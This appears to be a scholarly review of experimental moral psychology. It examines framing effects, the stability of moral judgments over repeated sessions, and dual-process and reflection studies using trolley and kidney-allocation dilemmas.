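The second premise assumes that framing is irrelevant to the truth. Some psychologists and philosophers reply that supposedly equivalent descriptions convey different information. McDonald and colleagues answer that critics must show this case by case, and that framing effects are still evidence of unreliability wherever the descriptions really are equivalent.

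This conclusion is compatible with moral beliefs being true and justified. But someone who finds it obvious that pulling the lever is wrong needs a further reason to be justified in believing it.

Demaree-Cotton objects that the second premise is too strong. If changing the wording altered one verdict in ten thousand, there would be a framing effect, but the judgments would still be highly reliable. The premise should apply only where an irrelevant factor is likely enough to determine the verdict, and the third premise must then be that this happens in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't give an exact threshold, but he says a belief is unjustified if it is reasonable to put its chance of error as high as 45 percent.

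Demaree-Cotton estimated how often framing changes people's verdicts by treating the difference between groups in each experiment as the share of people whose verdict depended on the frame. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the share who would have given the same verdict under either frame ranged from 60 to 96 percent and averaged 80 percent. She tentatively considers 80 percent high enough for a belief to be justified until there is a specific reason to doubt it. The average would have been higher if it had included comparisons with no significant effect.

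Some of the lowest figures are also doubtful. Four of them, between 66 and 75 percent, come from experiments that changed the person in the story from "Jim" or "John" to "you". Demaree-Cotton argues that this change could be morally relevant, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's. Horvath and Wiegmann also later failed to find an effect of this change.

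She also expects framing to matter less for ordinary moral questions, because experimenters mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insists, for instance, that no change of wording would shake his belief that torturing a child is wrong. He is surely right, but other moral beliefs need defending more. It is harder to say how far this resistance to framing extends to cases that people argue about.

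McDonald and colleagues reply that Demaree-Cotton omitted many published studies and made intuitions look more reliable than they are. They wrongly describe her review as mainly about valence framing. Her table contains effects of order and of the person in the story, but no comparison of lives saved with lives lost. The 80 percent figure and the pooled effect of 0.50 therefore summarise largely different experiments, and neither is evidence against the other. Their other criticism, about inferring from groups to individuals, is more serious.

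### How many individuals would change their answers

Suppose that 70 percent of one group approve of an act described as saving five people, and 50 percent of an otherwise similar group approve when the description mentions killing one. The 20-point gap is the minimum share of people who would answer differently under the other description. The table compares this minimum with the maximum, in percent of people.

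| Verdicts under the two descriptions | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve under both | 50 | 20 |
| Approve only when it mentions saving | 20 | 50 |
| Approve only when it mentions killing | 0 | 30 |
| Disapprove under both | 30 | 0 |
| Total who change | 20 | 80 |

Both columns produce the same group results. In general, if the approval rates are *p* and *q*, the share of people who change their answer is at least the difference between *p* and *q* and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. For Tversky and Kahneman's 72 and 22 percent, this share is between 50 and 94 percent.

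Demaree-Cotton's method always gives the lower limit, which is correct if nobody approves only when the description mentions killing. The upper limit is unlikely to be right, since it would require 30 percent of people to answer this way. Still, some people change their answers for no particular reason, which adds changes in both directions. The true figure is probably above the lower limit, but the group results don't show by how much. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers have to give both versions to the same people.

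Even if the average of 20 percent is correct, it could mean either that everyone's verdict depends on the frame a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always susceptible and the rest never are. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is in between, and McDonald and colleagues also treat the question as open.

The number of people who change their verdict has less to do with accuracy than the dispute suggests. If one verdict is correct under both descriptions, the average error is at least half the share who change, so a gap of 20 percentage points means an average error of at least 10 percent. The approval rates imply an even higher error. If approval is correct, 30 percent are wrong under one description and 50 percent under the other, for an average of 40 percent. If disapproval is correct, the average is 60 percent. These averages are the same in both columns of the table, but the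 columns differ in how the mistakes are spread across people. When few people change, many are right both times and many are wrong both times, whereas when many change, most people are right once and wrong once.

Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that Demaree-Cotton, in her conclusion, treats her 80 percent figure as a measure of reliability, although it measures only consistency.

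### Not knowing which judgments depend on the frame

Even if the 80 percent figure is right, one could reply that people can't tell in advance which of their judgments belong to the other 20 percent. Demaree-Cotton herself remarks that people outside a laboratory will rarely know whether a framing factor is present or which way it is influencing them. She uses this to justify giving every judgment the same average chance of depending on the frame, but it also supports the objection. If one banknote in five were forged and nobody could tell by looking, a shopkeeper would have good reason to check all of them.

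Whether a one-in-five chance calls for checking depends on how serious a mistake would be. McDonald and colleagues argue that it may be tolerable when little is at stake, but not when a wrong moral judgment could break up a family or a friendship. McDonald, Yin and colleagues argued in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), an earlier reply to the philosopher Joshua May, that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if May's low estimates of its extent were correct.

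Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, present a dilemma for sweeping arguments of this kind. Either the factor the argument cites is not a main basis for people's moral beliefs, or it doesn't make those beliefs unjustified. Framing seems to fit the first case, since wording is a poor basis for a belief but most moral beliefs don't depend on it. This is a good reply to the claim that framing discredits moral beliefs in general, but it is less effective against the demand for confirmation, because a factor that is rarely the main basis for a belief can still decide a close case.

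The chance that an irrelevant factor determines a verdict could also grow when several are present. If three factors each had an independent 20 percent chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be about 49 percent. Demaree-Cotton knew of no experiments on how such factors combine, and McDonald and colleagues still listed the question as unanswered in 2021.

It is fairly easy to check whether a known framing affects a judgment. Someone who approves of a policy because it will save 200 of 600 people can restate it as letting 400 die and see whether she still approves. If she does, she has answered the worry that this wording swayed that judgment. This check falls far short of deriving the judgment from other beliefs, and it doesn't protect her against framings she hasn't thought of.

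### Strength of intuitions and judgments about reasons

Counting changed verdicts may miss some effects of framing. Andow argues that framing can make an intuition stronger or weaker without reversing it, and that this matters because philosophers weigh intuitions against one another. For example, two people might both believe that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If one feels much more strongly about the first belief and the other about the second, they will probably design different benefit systems.

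The argument is sound, but in the evidence for it, changes in how strongly people agree are hard to separate from changes of verdict. One of Andow's examples is the trapdoor case in the trolley series by Wiegmann and his colleagues. When the order of the cases was reversed, average agreement that Karl should act fell from 3.24 to 2.12 on a six-point scale. Both averages are on the disapproving side, but Demaree-Cotton's table shows that the share who disapproved rose from 52 to 80 percent, so at least part of the shift was a difference in verdicts.

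Some intuitionists, following W. D. Ross, have a different reply to Sinnott-Armstrong. They claim only that people can simply see what counts for or against pulling the lever, such as the fact that it would kill someone, not whether pulling it is permissible. If framing affects verdicts but not judgments about reasons, the objection doesn't apply to their view.

Andow later tested this in experiments that Dabbagh (2021) describes and partly repeats in *Intuitions about moral relevance*. Participants read trolley cases and rated whether the bystander's death counted against the action and whether saving the five counted in its favour. Andow found that framing had little or no effect on these ratings. Agreement with such apparently obvious statements was only about 72 percent in one experiment, which is a less welcome result for intuitionists. About one participant in five also said that a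 consideration counted in Push but not in Switch, or the other way round.

Dabbagh suspected that many participants had misunderstood the question and were saying whether the action was right overall. He gave some people Andow's wording and others a version that first asked what should be done, then explained that they should judge each consideration on its own. The new version also replaced the rating scale with a choice between "agree" and "disagree". In his second experiment, which had 399 participants and varied the order of the cases, agreement was 66 percent with the original wording and 87 percent with the new one. Inconsistent answers across the two cases fell from 26 to 12 percent.

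The order effect disappeared too. With the original wording, 91 percent agreed that saving the five counted in favour of diverting the trolley when Switch came first, compared with 62 percent when it followed Push. With the new wording, the figures were 95 and 93 percent. For comparison, 90 percent of participants correctly solved a simple puzzle about which of three people was the shortest, so agreement with the moral statements was about as high as one could expect from an online survey.

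Dabbagh changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change removed the effect. His experiments also varied order and the person in the story, not whether outcomes were described as lives saved or lost. But they are good evidence that unclear questions can make moral judgments look less stable than they are. They are less helpful for difficult cases. People who agree that one death counts against pulling the lever and five lives count in favour still have to decide which matters more, and framing effects appear in verdicts of this kind.

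## The same people asked the same question twice

Suppose 100 people judge a trolley case that mentions saving the five. A week later they judge a version that mentions killing the one, and 30 of them change their verdict. Some of the 30 might have changed it even if the wording had stayed the same. Asking the same people twice shows how many of them changed their answer, which group totals can't show. But to estimate how many changed because of the wording, we also need to know how often people change their answer to an identical question.

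In 2021, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect by giving the same people both framings. They concluded that their results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is less favourable to moral intuitions than Demaree-Cotton's conclusion, which was based on group totals. They also described all earlier experiments on moral framing as between-subject, which is not quite right, since the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues included some within-subject experiments. To work out how much of the change in a within-subject experiment comes from the framing, researchers need to know the human noise floor, which is how much people's answers change when the question stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong later measured this.

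### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which an action would kill one person and save five. Participants rated each action from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) through 4 (neither) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with new names for the characters to make the stories harder to recognise. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so differences in order can't explain changes in their ratings.

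On average, 49 percent of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14 percent reversed their verdict, moving from one side of the midpoint to the other. About another 11 percent moved onto or off the midpoint. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were larger than a move between 3 and 5. The share of participants who reversed ranged from 8 percent in a dilemma called Transplant to 20 percent in one called Gas. Judgments of the push from the footbridge, which order hardly affected in the earlier experiments, were fairly steady here too, with 10 percent of participants reversing.

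The correlation between the two weeks' ratings was 0.66. Helzer and colleagues found the same figure in 2017, in the only earlier study to look directly at the stability of such judgments, and called their participants' judgments highly consistent. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies calculated the correlation differently. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately and then averaged the results. Averaging each person's answers first removes some of the random variation, so it should give a higher correlation. A correlation is also a poor guide to how many people contradict themselves, because it can be perfect even if everyone moves up the scale by a point and some of them cross the midpoint.

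More than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict. Thirty-three percent did so on one dilemma and 21 percent on two or more, while 46 percent never did. If reversals had been spread randomly among participants, at the rate found for each dilemma, about 41 percent would have had none and about 40 percent would have had one. Participants thus differed only slightly in how prone they were to reversing.

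Answers to sacrificial dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable, at least compared with answers to other things psychologists ask about, even though the dilemmas set strong moral considerations against each other. Rehren's (2020) master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires about morality and found that all three were similarly stable. Earlier studies of one of the questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, had reported correlations between sessions ranging from 0.46 to 0.82, depending on the study and the topic.

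Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some researchers use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not. About one person in seven would be classified differently a week later, which is too many for that purpose. By itself, though, a reversal rate of 14 percent implies only that at least 7 percent of the verdicts were wrong, and a process with that error rate could still be reliable enough for many purposes. So they go too far when they argue that a process can't be reliable if it produces incompatible intuitions on different days for no good reason. They concede that it isn't clear how reliable such judgments must be when lives are at stake.

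### Which patient should get the kidney

Two sessions can show that a person changed her answer, but not whether she usually gives one answer and occasionally gives another. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They were interested in stability because developers have proposed using people's survey answers to train AI systems that help allocate scarce medical resources, and these surveys usually ask each question only once.

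Each question described two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, and six pairs recurred in every session. The researchers chose three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial, and they varied the patients' positions on the screen and the order of the details. They analysed answers from 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second, where each recurring pair appeared twice per session.

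In one controversial pair in the second experiment, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and patient B would gain 20. However, A had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while B had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. Participants chose A 53 percent of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched her more frequent choice. Stability averaged 90 percent on the only pair that turned out to be controversial in the first experiment, and between 86 and 88 percent on the three controversial pairs in the second. On the easy pairs, it was at least 99 percent in both experiments. Only five of the 52 people in the second experiment never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

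These percentages make people look more stable than the flip rate would. Someone who chooses A eight times and B twice is 80 percent stable by this measure, but two of her ten answers picked at random have about a 36 percent chance of differing. By the same reasoning, the average and spread of stability on the controversial pairs imply about a 20 percent chance that two of a person's answers would differ. This is somewhat higher than the 14 percent for the sacrificial dilemmas, but the kidney questions had no midpoint for people who couldn't decide.

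The noise floor for people is therefore close to zero for easy choices and perhaps 15 to 20 percent for hard ones, so an experimenter can't measure it on one set of questions and assume it applies to another. The higher noise on hard questions makes it more difficult to learn a person's values from her choices, because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, those questions reveal the most about how she weighs one consideration against another.

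Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to each person's choices and used them to predict that person's answers to every possible pair. In the second experiment, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73 percent. They find it surprising that people agree with themselves so little more than with others. But each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of a person's sessions. Models fitted to single sessions of a perfectly consistent artificial chooser agreed only 89 percent of the time, so a good part of the apparent self-disagreement comes from too little data.

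### Why people change their answers

A person may change her answer because she wasn't paying attention, the options seem about equally good to her, she has found a reason to change her mind, or an irrelevant factor influenced her. Repeating the question shows only whether her answer changed. Distinguishing these causes requires more data, and both studies include some.

Inattention should affect easy questions as well as hard ones. In the second kidney experiment, people departed from their usual choice on at most 1 percent of the easy questions. Someone who clicks at random departs from it half the time, so random clicking on about 2 percent of the questions would explain this. The same amount of random clicking would account for only about one percentage point of the 12 to 14 percent instability on the controversial pairs. Unless people paid much less attention to the controversial pairs,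 inattention explains very little of that instability.

Haste doesn't explain the instability either. When Boerstler and colleagues counted only answers that took at least nine seconds, average stability on the recurring pairs was 92 percent, compared with 93 percent for all answers. On each controversial pair in the second experiment, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer than the others. For the pair described above, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1. This doesn't show that thinking longer makes judgments less stable, because nobody was assigned to think longer, and people probably took more time when they found the choice difficult.

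Inattention is harder to rule out with the sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded people who failed an attention check, including 68 of the 356 who returned for the second week. With so many failures, some inattentive people probably passed, and the study had no easy dilemmas to show how often they made careless mistakes.

Near-indifference has better support. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to details such as years of life and dependents, and scored each patient accordingly. On the controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a rank correlation of 0.54). The number of details that differed mattered less. One easy pair differed in all five details, as the controversial pairs did, but its stability was still 99 percent.

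This analysis is partly circular, because the choices used to estimate the weights included the answers to the recurring pairs. If someone wavered over a pair, that by itself would tend to give the two patients similar scores. But most of the questions were about other pairs, so the circularity probably accounts for only part of the correlation.

If a person is indifferent and the two patients have equally strong claims, choosing A on Monday and B on Tuesday is not a mistake. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients aren't indifferent to the choice. That is true, but it supports using a fair tie-breaking rule more than it shows that either choice was wrong. A survey could let people declare a tie. It could also make one patient's case slightly stronger, for instance by adding a year of life. People who were indifferent should then consistently choose that patient, whereas people who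 were torn between different kinds of claim might still waver.

If people change their minds for reasons, the change should usually last. In a third round of *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, again about a week later, 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas. For those who had reversed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two rounds, the odds of reversing it in the third were about five times as high as for others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong infer that changes did not generally persist, and that most were therefore not based on reasons.

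The inference is weaker than it looks, because a fair number of the reversals could have been lasting changes of mind. If all of them were, nobody would reverse again. If people instead chose between two answers at random, each with a fixed leaning, half of those who reversed would reverse again the next time, because a departure from the usual answer is usually followed by a return, and a return usually lasts. The fivefold odds and the overall reversal rate of 12 percent in the third round suggest that about a third of those who reversed did so again. This is a rough estimate, and some of the others may have moved to the midpoint rather than kept their new answer.

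Participants' own reports are better evidence that reasons were not the main cause. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, but only 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind as a result. That group accounted for 19 percent of the reversals between the first two rounds, so they reversed their verdicts not much more often than the others did. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who changed either. People may be poor at remembering why they changed their minds, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a more direct test, in which people read arguments against their verdicts between rounds.

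The remaining cause, an irrelevant factor, is easiest to detect when the experimenter controls it and it moves answers in a consistent direction. Landy (2023) had 134 students attend two sessions about two weeks apart. In one session they chose between options or rated them, and in the other they did a matching task, in which people typically supply a value that would make two options equal. Choosing and rating gave nearly the same results, but matching differed from both by 0.81 standard deviations. Random changes would not produce such a large shift in the average. According to *Moral preference reversals* (2024), which reports this and related experiments, people at least sometimes construct their moral judgments in the moment, depending on the task. If so, some people may have no settled answer for a survey to discover.

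Unrecorded factors are harder to identify. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, drink and a smelly bin near the computer as possible influences, though the evidence that disgust affects moral judgment is very weak. In a study that only repeats the question, changes caused by such factors would look like random variation, so they are part of the noise floor. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter could give half the participants the same wording in both sessions and the other half two different wordings, then compare how often each group changes its verdicts.

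## People answering at once, after reflection, and with cases side by side

About one person in seven reverses their verdict on a sacrificial dilemma within a week without being asked to reconsider it, so experimenters have to control how much people reflect to find out what reflection contributes. Many have done so to test a theory that immediate and reasoned judgments tend to differ in content as well as speed.

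### The dual-process account

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues introduced the theory in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (Greene, 2009) summarizes it as the view that automatic emotional responses drive typical rule-based judgments and controlled thought drives typical cost–benefit ones. The thought of pushing a stranger off a footbridge triggers a quick feeling that the act is wrong, and anyone who approves of the push must override that feeling by reasoning. Pulling a lever provokes little feeling, so most people count the lives and approve. The theory therefore predicts that people who can't think properly will give more rule-based answers, above all in cases like Push.

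The 2001 evidence came from brain scans and response times. Greene and his colleagues distinguished "personal" dilemmas such as Push, in which someone directly inflicts serious bodily harm, from "impersonal" ones such as Switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that neuroscientists then associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in areas associated with working memory. People were also slowest when they approved of a personal harm, as one would expect if they had to override a feeling.

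Both findings are weaker than they look. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* points out that the scans showed a difference between dilemmas, not between answers, so they don't show that approving and disapproving of the same act involve different brain areas. McGuire and colleagues later reanalysed the response times, and Greene accepted that they had overturned his interpretation. One problem is that rare answers tend to be slow, whatever their content. According to *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Baron and colleagues found that rule-based answers were typically quicker in cases like Push, but no quicker in dilemmas where both answers were equally likely.

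### Mental load and time limits

A better test is to distract people while they think. *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 82 people judged personal dilemmas, some of them while watching for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. The extra task made people about 0.75 seconds slower to give cost–benefit answers but did not slow rule-based answers. This fits the theory that only cost–benefit answers take effort. The theory also predicted that the task would make cost–benefit answers less common, but it did not. Perhaps participants made up for the distraction by taking a little longer.

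Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas that had divided opinion in a pilot study, and asked whether the proposed action was morally right. After reading each dilemma, one group had 8 seconds to answer and the other had to wait 3 minutes before answering. In a second experiment, 80 students could take as long as they liked, but the researchers told half to answer quickly and intuitively and the other half to deliberate. The table gives the percentage of rule-based answers.

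| Type of dilemma | 8-second limit | 3-minute wait | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, harm as a means | 52 | 31 | 50 | 32 |
| Personal, harm as a side effect | 21 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| Impersonal | 42 | 35 | 41 | 39 |

Only the differences in the top row are statistically significant. That row covers three dilemmas, including one about throwing somebody out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The theory predicts this pattern, and the two experiments gave very similar results. However, both samples were small. The students also spent about 27 seconds reading each dilemma before the 8 seconds began, so they may have formed an opinion by then. On average, the hurried group took less than 3 seconds to answer.

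The larger experiments in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* don't fit the theory. Among 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, time pressure had no significant overall effect. In Push, the theory's central case, it had a significant effect opposite to the one predicted, with 25 percent of hurried participants approving of the push and 15 percent of those who had to wait. Fewer hurried participants approved in the lifeboat case (46 versus 51 percent), as the theory predicts, but this difference was at the edge of significance. A further 311 Swedish students judged the dilemmas with or without a mental load. Under load, 46 percent of answers favoured the greater good, compared with 51 percent without it, but the difference was not significant.

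The 35-second limit included time to read the dilemma, and Suter and Hertwig's hurried students took about 30 seconds to read and answer, so the limit may not have been too generous. But the researchers tested whether time pressure worked on a different task, with a limit of 7 seconds. That doesn't show that 35 seconds was short enough to prevent people from thinking about a trolley. In the 7-second task, other participants chose which of two bowls offered the better chance of drawing a coloured jellybean. Under time pressure 34 percent chose the worse bowl, compared with 18 percent after a delay.

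Rehren's meta-analysis of 68 studies found that preventing or encouraging deliberation shifted answers in the predicted direction by 0.06 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. If opinion is evenly divided, that is roughly the difference between 51 and 49 percent. Small studies with results against the theory were scarce, and correcting for this changed the estimate to −0.02. The effect was only 0.05 for personal dilemmas that divide opinion, which Greene had recommended as the proper test.

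A defender of the theory could reply that many of the manipulations failed. Studies whose manipulations passed a check did show a significant effect of 0.11, so there may be a small effect when people think more or less than usual. I would not put much weight on this figure, because it isn't corrected for missing studies, and experiments that combined several manipulations found a small effect in the opposite direction. Rehren adds that if most of the manipulations failed, the studies are not evidence for or against the theory.

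The average could be near zero even if many verdicts changed, in opposite directions. In Rehren's data, about 81 percent of the variation was between results from the same study. Deliberation may therefore affect verdicts on some dilemmas without generally favouring either answer, as the results for Push and the lifeboat suggest.

It is also doubtful that the type of answer reveals how someone reached it. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* gives the example of an even split in a trolley case. Researchers usually infer that half the participants weighed consequences and half followed a rule, but the same split would appear if everybody answered at random. People can also accept a harm because they feel little for the victim, which *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* treats as a second path to cost–benefit answers. Duke and Bègue (2015)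 found in *The drunk utilitarian* that people with more alcohol in their blood gave more such answers, although the alcohol presumably did not improve their reasoning.

Rule-based answers are just as ambiguous. In the standard dilemma, following the rule means doing nothing, so a general reluctance to act leads to the same answer as respect for the rule. Gawronski and colleagues (2017) therefore wrote dilemmas in which the rule sometimes required action, and separately varied whether acting would do more good than harm. Memorising a string of characters mainly made participants more inclined to do nothing, regardless of the rule or the consequences.

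Time pressure may also push people toward socially desirable answers. *Rushing to Appear Virtuous* describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans answered a questionnaire either quickly or slowly, and the quick group gave more of these answers. A hurried participant who refuses to push the stranger may be giving the answer that makes her look good, which may not be the one she finds intuitive.

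### First answers and second thoughts

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, asked each person twice, because comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one can't show what an individual would have answered first. Psychologists call this the two-response method.

1. The participant reads the background to a dilemma and memorises a pattern of dots.
2. The question appears, and she has to answer before a deadline while remembering the pattern.
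3. She reproduces the pattern, so that the researchers can check that she attended to it.
4. The same dilemma appears again without a deadline or a memory task, and she gives a final answer after as much thought as she likes.

In all four of their studies, Bago and De Neys found that most answers did not change after reflection. When the final answer favoured the greater good, the first answer already did in more than 70 percent of cases. So if 60 out of 100 people finally accepted a harm, at least 42 of them would have accepted it at once. This contradicts the idea that people must correct an immediate rule-based reaction to reach a cost–benefit answer, which predicts that most people who end with a cost–benefit answer started with a rule-based one.

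*Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, treats these findings and those of Gawronski and colleagues as evidence against the theory, and says that it is hard to find a view that fits all the studies taken at face value. The conflict with Suter and Hertwig's results is smaller than it looks. In their dilemmas about harm as a means, 48 percent of answers favoured the greater good under the 8-second limit and 69 percent did after the 3-minute wait. If the extra time changed answers in that direction only, then about 70 percent of the cost–benefit answers given after the wait (48 of every 69) did not depend on it. The same calculation gives about 74 percent for their second experiment. Even the experiments most favourable to Greene's theory therefore suggest that people reach most cost–benefit answers quickly.

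The two-response method has its own weaknesses. People may repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would make reflection seem less influential than it is. On the other hand, some of the changes are presumably noise, and a study would need a group that answers twice under a deadline to measure how many. A deadline and a dot pattern make a long process of correction before the first answer unlikely, but they can't rule out all reasoning.

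There is also evidence that people who give rule-based answers notice the reasons against those answers. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) compared ordinary dilemmas with versions in which the rule and the consequences favoured the same choice. People who refused to cause the harm were less confident when refusing would lead to more deaths, even under a memory load. On this view, people immediately think of both the rule and the consequences, and the stronger consideration usually determines the verdict.

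Greene accepts much of this in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), writing that De Neys makes a "compelling case" that sacrificial dilemmas don't set fast processes against slow ones. He still believes that distinct emotional and rational processes produce the conflicting responses, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage, but he concludes that the theory needs revision. If people can give both kinds of answer immediately, then even if cost–benefit answers are better, it doesn't follow that people should think longer.

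### Telling people to reflect

Philosophers who distrust experiments on ordinary people's intuitions often object that the participants answered too hastily. According to this reflection defence, only careful judgments count as evidence in philosophy, and the experiments haven't measured those. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that reflection would change people's answers and bring them closer to philosophers' answers. Their cases concern knowledge and the reference of names, not morality. However, philosophers largely agree on these cases, so their answers provide a rough standard of accuracy, which trolley cases lack.

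In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the correct time. Philosophers mostly think that she doesn't know what time it is, while other people are divided. Researchers tried four ways of making people reflect on the case. They made participants wait 40 seconds, promised double pay for the right answer, warned them that they would have to explain their answers, or gave them a math puzzle beforehand. None of these made a significant difference among 179 participants. In a replication with 264 people, the offer of double pay moved people away from the philosophers' answer.

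*On Second Thought* reports that, across all five of its experiments, with more than 1,800 participants, people gave the same judgments when prompted to reflect as under ordinary conditions. Those who took longer over the clock case did not answer differently either. The individual experiments could have missed small effects, but they would probably have detected the large improvement that the reflection defence seems to require.

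Kneer and colleagues tested only what they call thin reflection, meaning attention and mental effort. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen defends a more demanding standard. He thinks we can know what someone really thinks about a case only after discussing it with them, varying the examples and drawing out the implications. Kneer and colleagues reply that the more demanding the standard, the less likely philosophers' own judgments are to meet it. This is a fair reply to philosophers who rely on their intuitions without such discussions, but it doesn't show that the discussions would be useless.

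The experiments also don't test directly whether reflection protects people from irrelevant factors. The average verdict can stay the same while individual verdicts become less dependent on order or wording. Kneer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who scored well on tests of reflective thinking were no less susceptible to the effects of presentation order or font. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made philosophers wait before answering, and the delay did not reduce order effects. The evidence about stability is more limited than the evidence about accuracy, and no more encouraging.

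*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) gives more support to reflection. Participants who took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, before responding to moral dilemmas gave more cost–benefit answers than those who took it afterwards. The samples were small, so this result is not very secure. Later studies found little support for a related claim, that people who do well on the test also give more cost–benefit answers. Aktas and colleagues (2017) found correlations of 0.15 and 0.00 in two samples of about 250 people, and Cova and colleagues (2018) found one of 0.08 among 316.

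Paxton and his colleagues' other experiment is more informative. Participants read about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and then read an argument that this was not wrong. Some read a strong argument that the reader's disgust was an evolved response to the danger of birth defects, which contraception had removed. Others read a weak argument about increasing the amount of love in the world. Some participants could judge immediately and others had to wait two minutes. The strength of the argument affected judgments only among those who waited. They judged the siblings' behaviour more leniently after reading the strong argument.

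In that experiment, time seems to have helped people respond to a reason they had just received. This is better evidence of improvement than a change of verdict alone, because reliable reasoning should distinguish good arguments from bad ones. But this was one experiment about one story, and someone who thinks incest is wrong for other reasons could deny that the strong argument should have persuaded anybody.

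A result from Suter and Hertwig suggests that a delay can affect moral judgments without conscious reasoning. They distracted 34 students for 3 minutes and then asked for an intuitive answer. In the dilemmas about harm as a means, 31 percent of the answers were rule-based, the same share as among students who had deliberated for 3 minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the distracted students had been thinking unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that a first emotional reaction had faded. On either explanation, conscious reasoning may not have caused the difference between quick and slow answers in their main experiment.

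### Comparing cases and imagining oneself in them

Experimenters can also ask people to compare cases, rather than telling them to think harder. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No Luck for Moral Luck*, studied cases like that of two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. When separate groups each judged one agent, the outcome influenced their judgments of wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. But when the same people judged both agents, the vast majority considered them equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. They still tended to recommend more punishment for the agent whose action had the worse outcome.

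Kneer and Machery attribute the effect of outcomes on the separate groups to a difference in perceived risk. Someone who reads that a driver killed a pedestrian thinks the drive was more dangerous to begin with, and therefore more negligent, than someone who reads that the driver got home safely. Seeing both stories makes it obvious that the drivers took the same risk. If this explanation is right, comparison corrects a factual mistake, which is a good reason to prefer the verdicts people reach by comparing. The mistake is understandable, since a death is some evidence that an activity was dangerous. The explanation does not settle whether luck ought to affect blame, because a philosopher who thinks it should can accept that the two risks were equal.

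It is harder to say whether comparison improves verdicts on trolley cases. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, found that people answered Switch and Push more consistently when they considered both at the same time. But consistent answers can be wrong. If the Doctrine of the Double Effect is true, someone who correctly distinguished the cases when she saw them separately might stop doing so once she notices that the numbers of deaths are the same.

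The cases people compare can influence which features they notice. Bartels (2008) found that drawing attention to broken moral rules encourages rule-based reactions, while drawing attention to costs and benefits weakens them. Two trolley stories with identical death counts make the numbers easy to compare, whereas a trolley story next to a murder might emphasise the killing. Testing whether comparison makes judgments more stable would therefore also require varying the comparison case.

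Comparing cases also doesn't automatically remove a puzzling pattern in people's judgments. People are more willing to say that a businessman knew about a side effect of his policy if it was harmful than if it was helpful. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect* (2026) tested the view that this asymmetry is an error by showing participants both cases at once, giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test, and explaining the effect to them. It presents its three studies as a challenge to that view. These studies are about judgments of knowledge rather than of right and wrong, but the design would work just as well for framing effects on moral verdicts.

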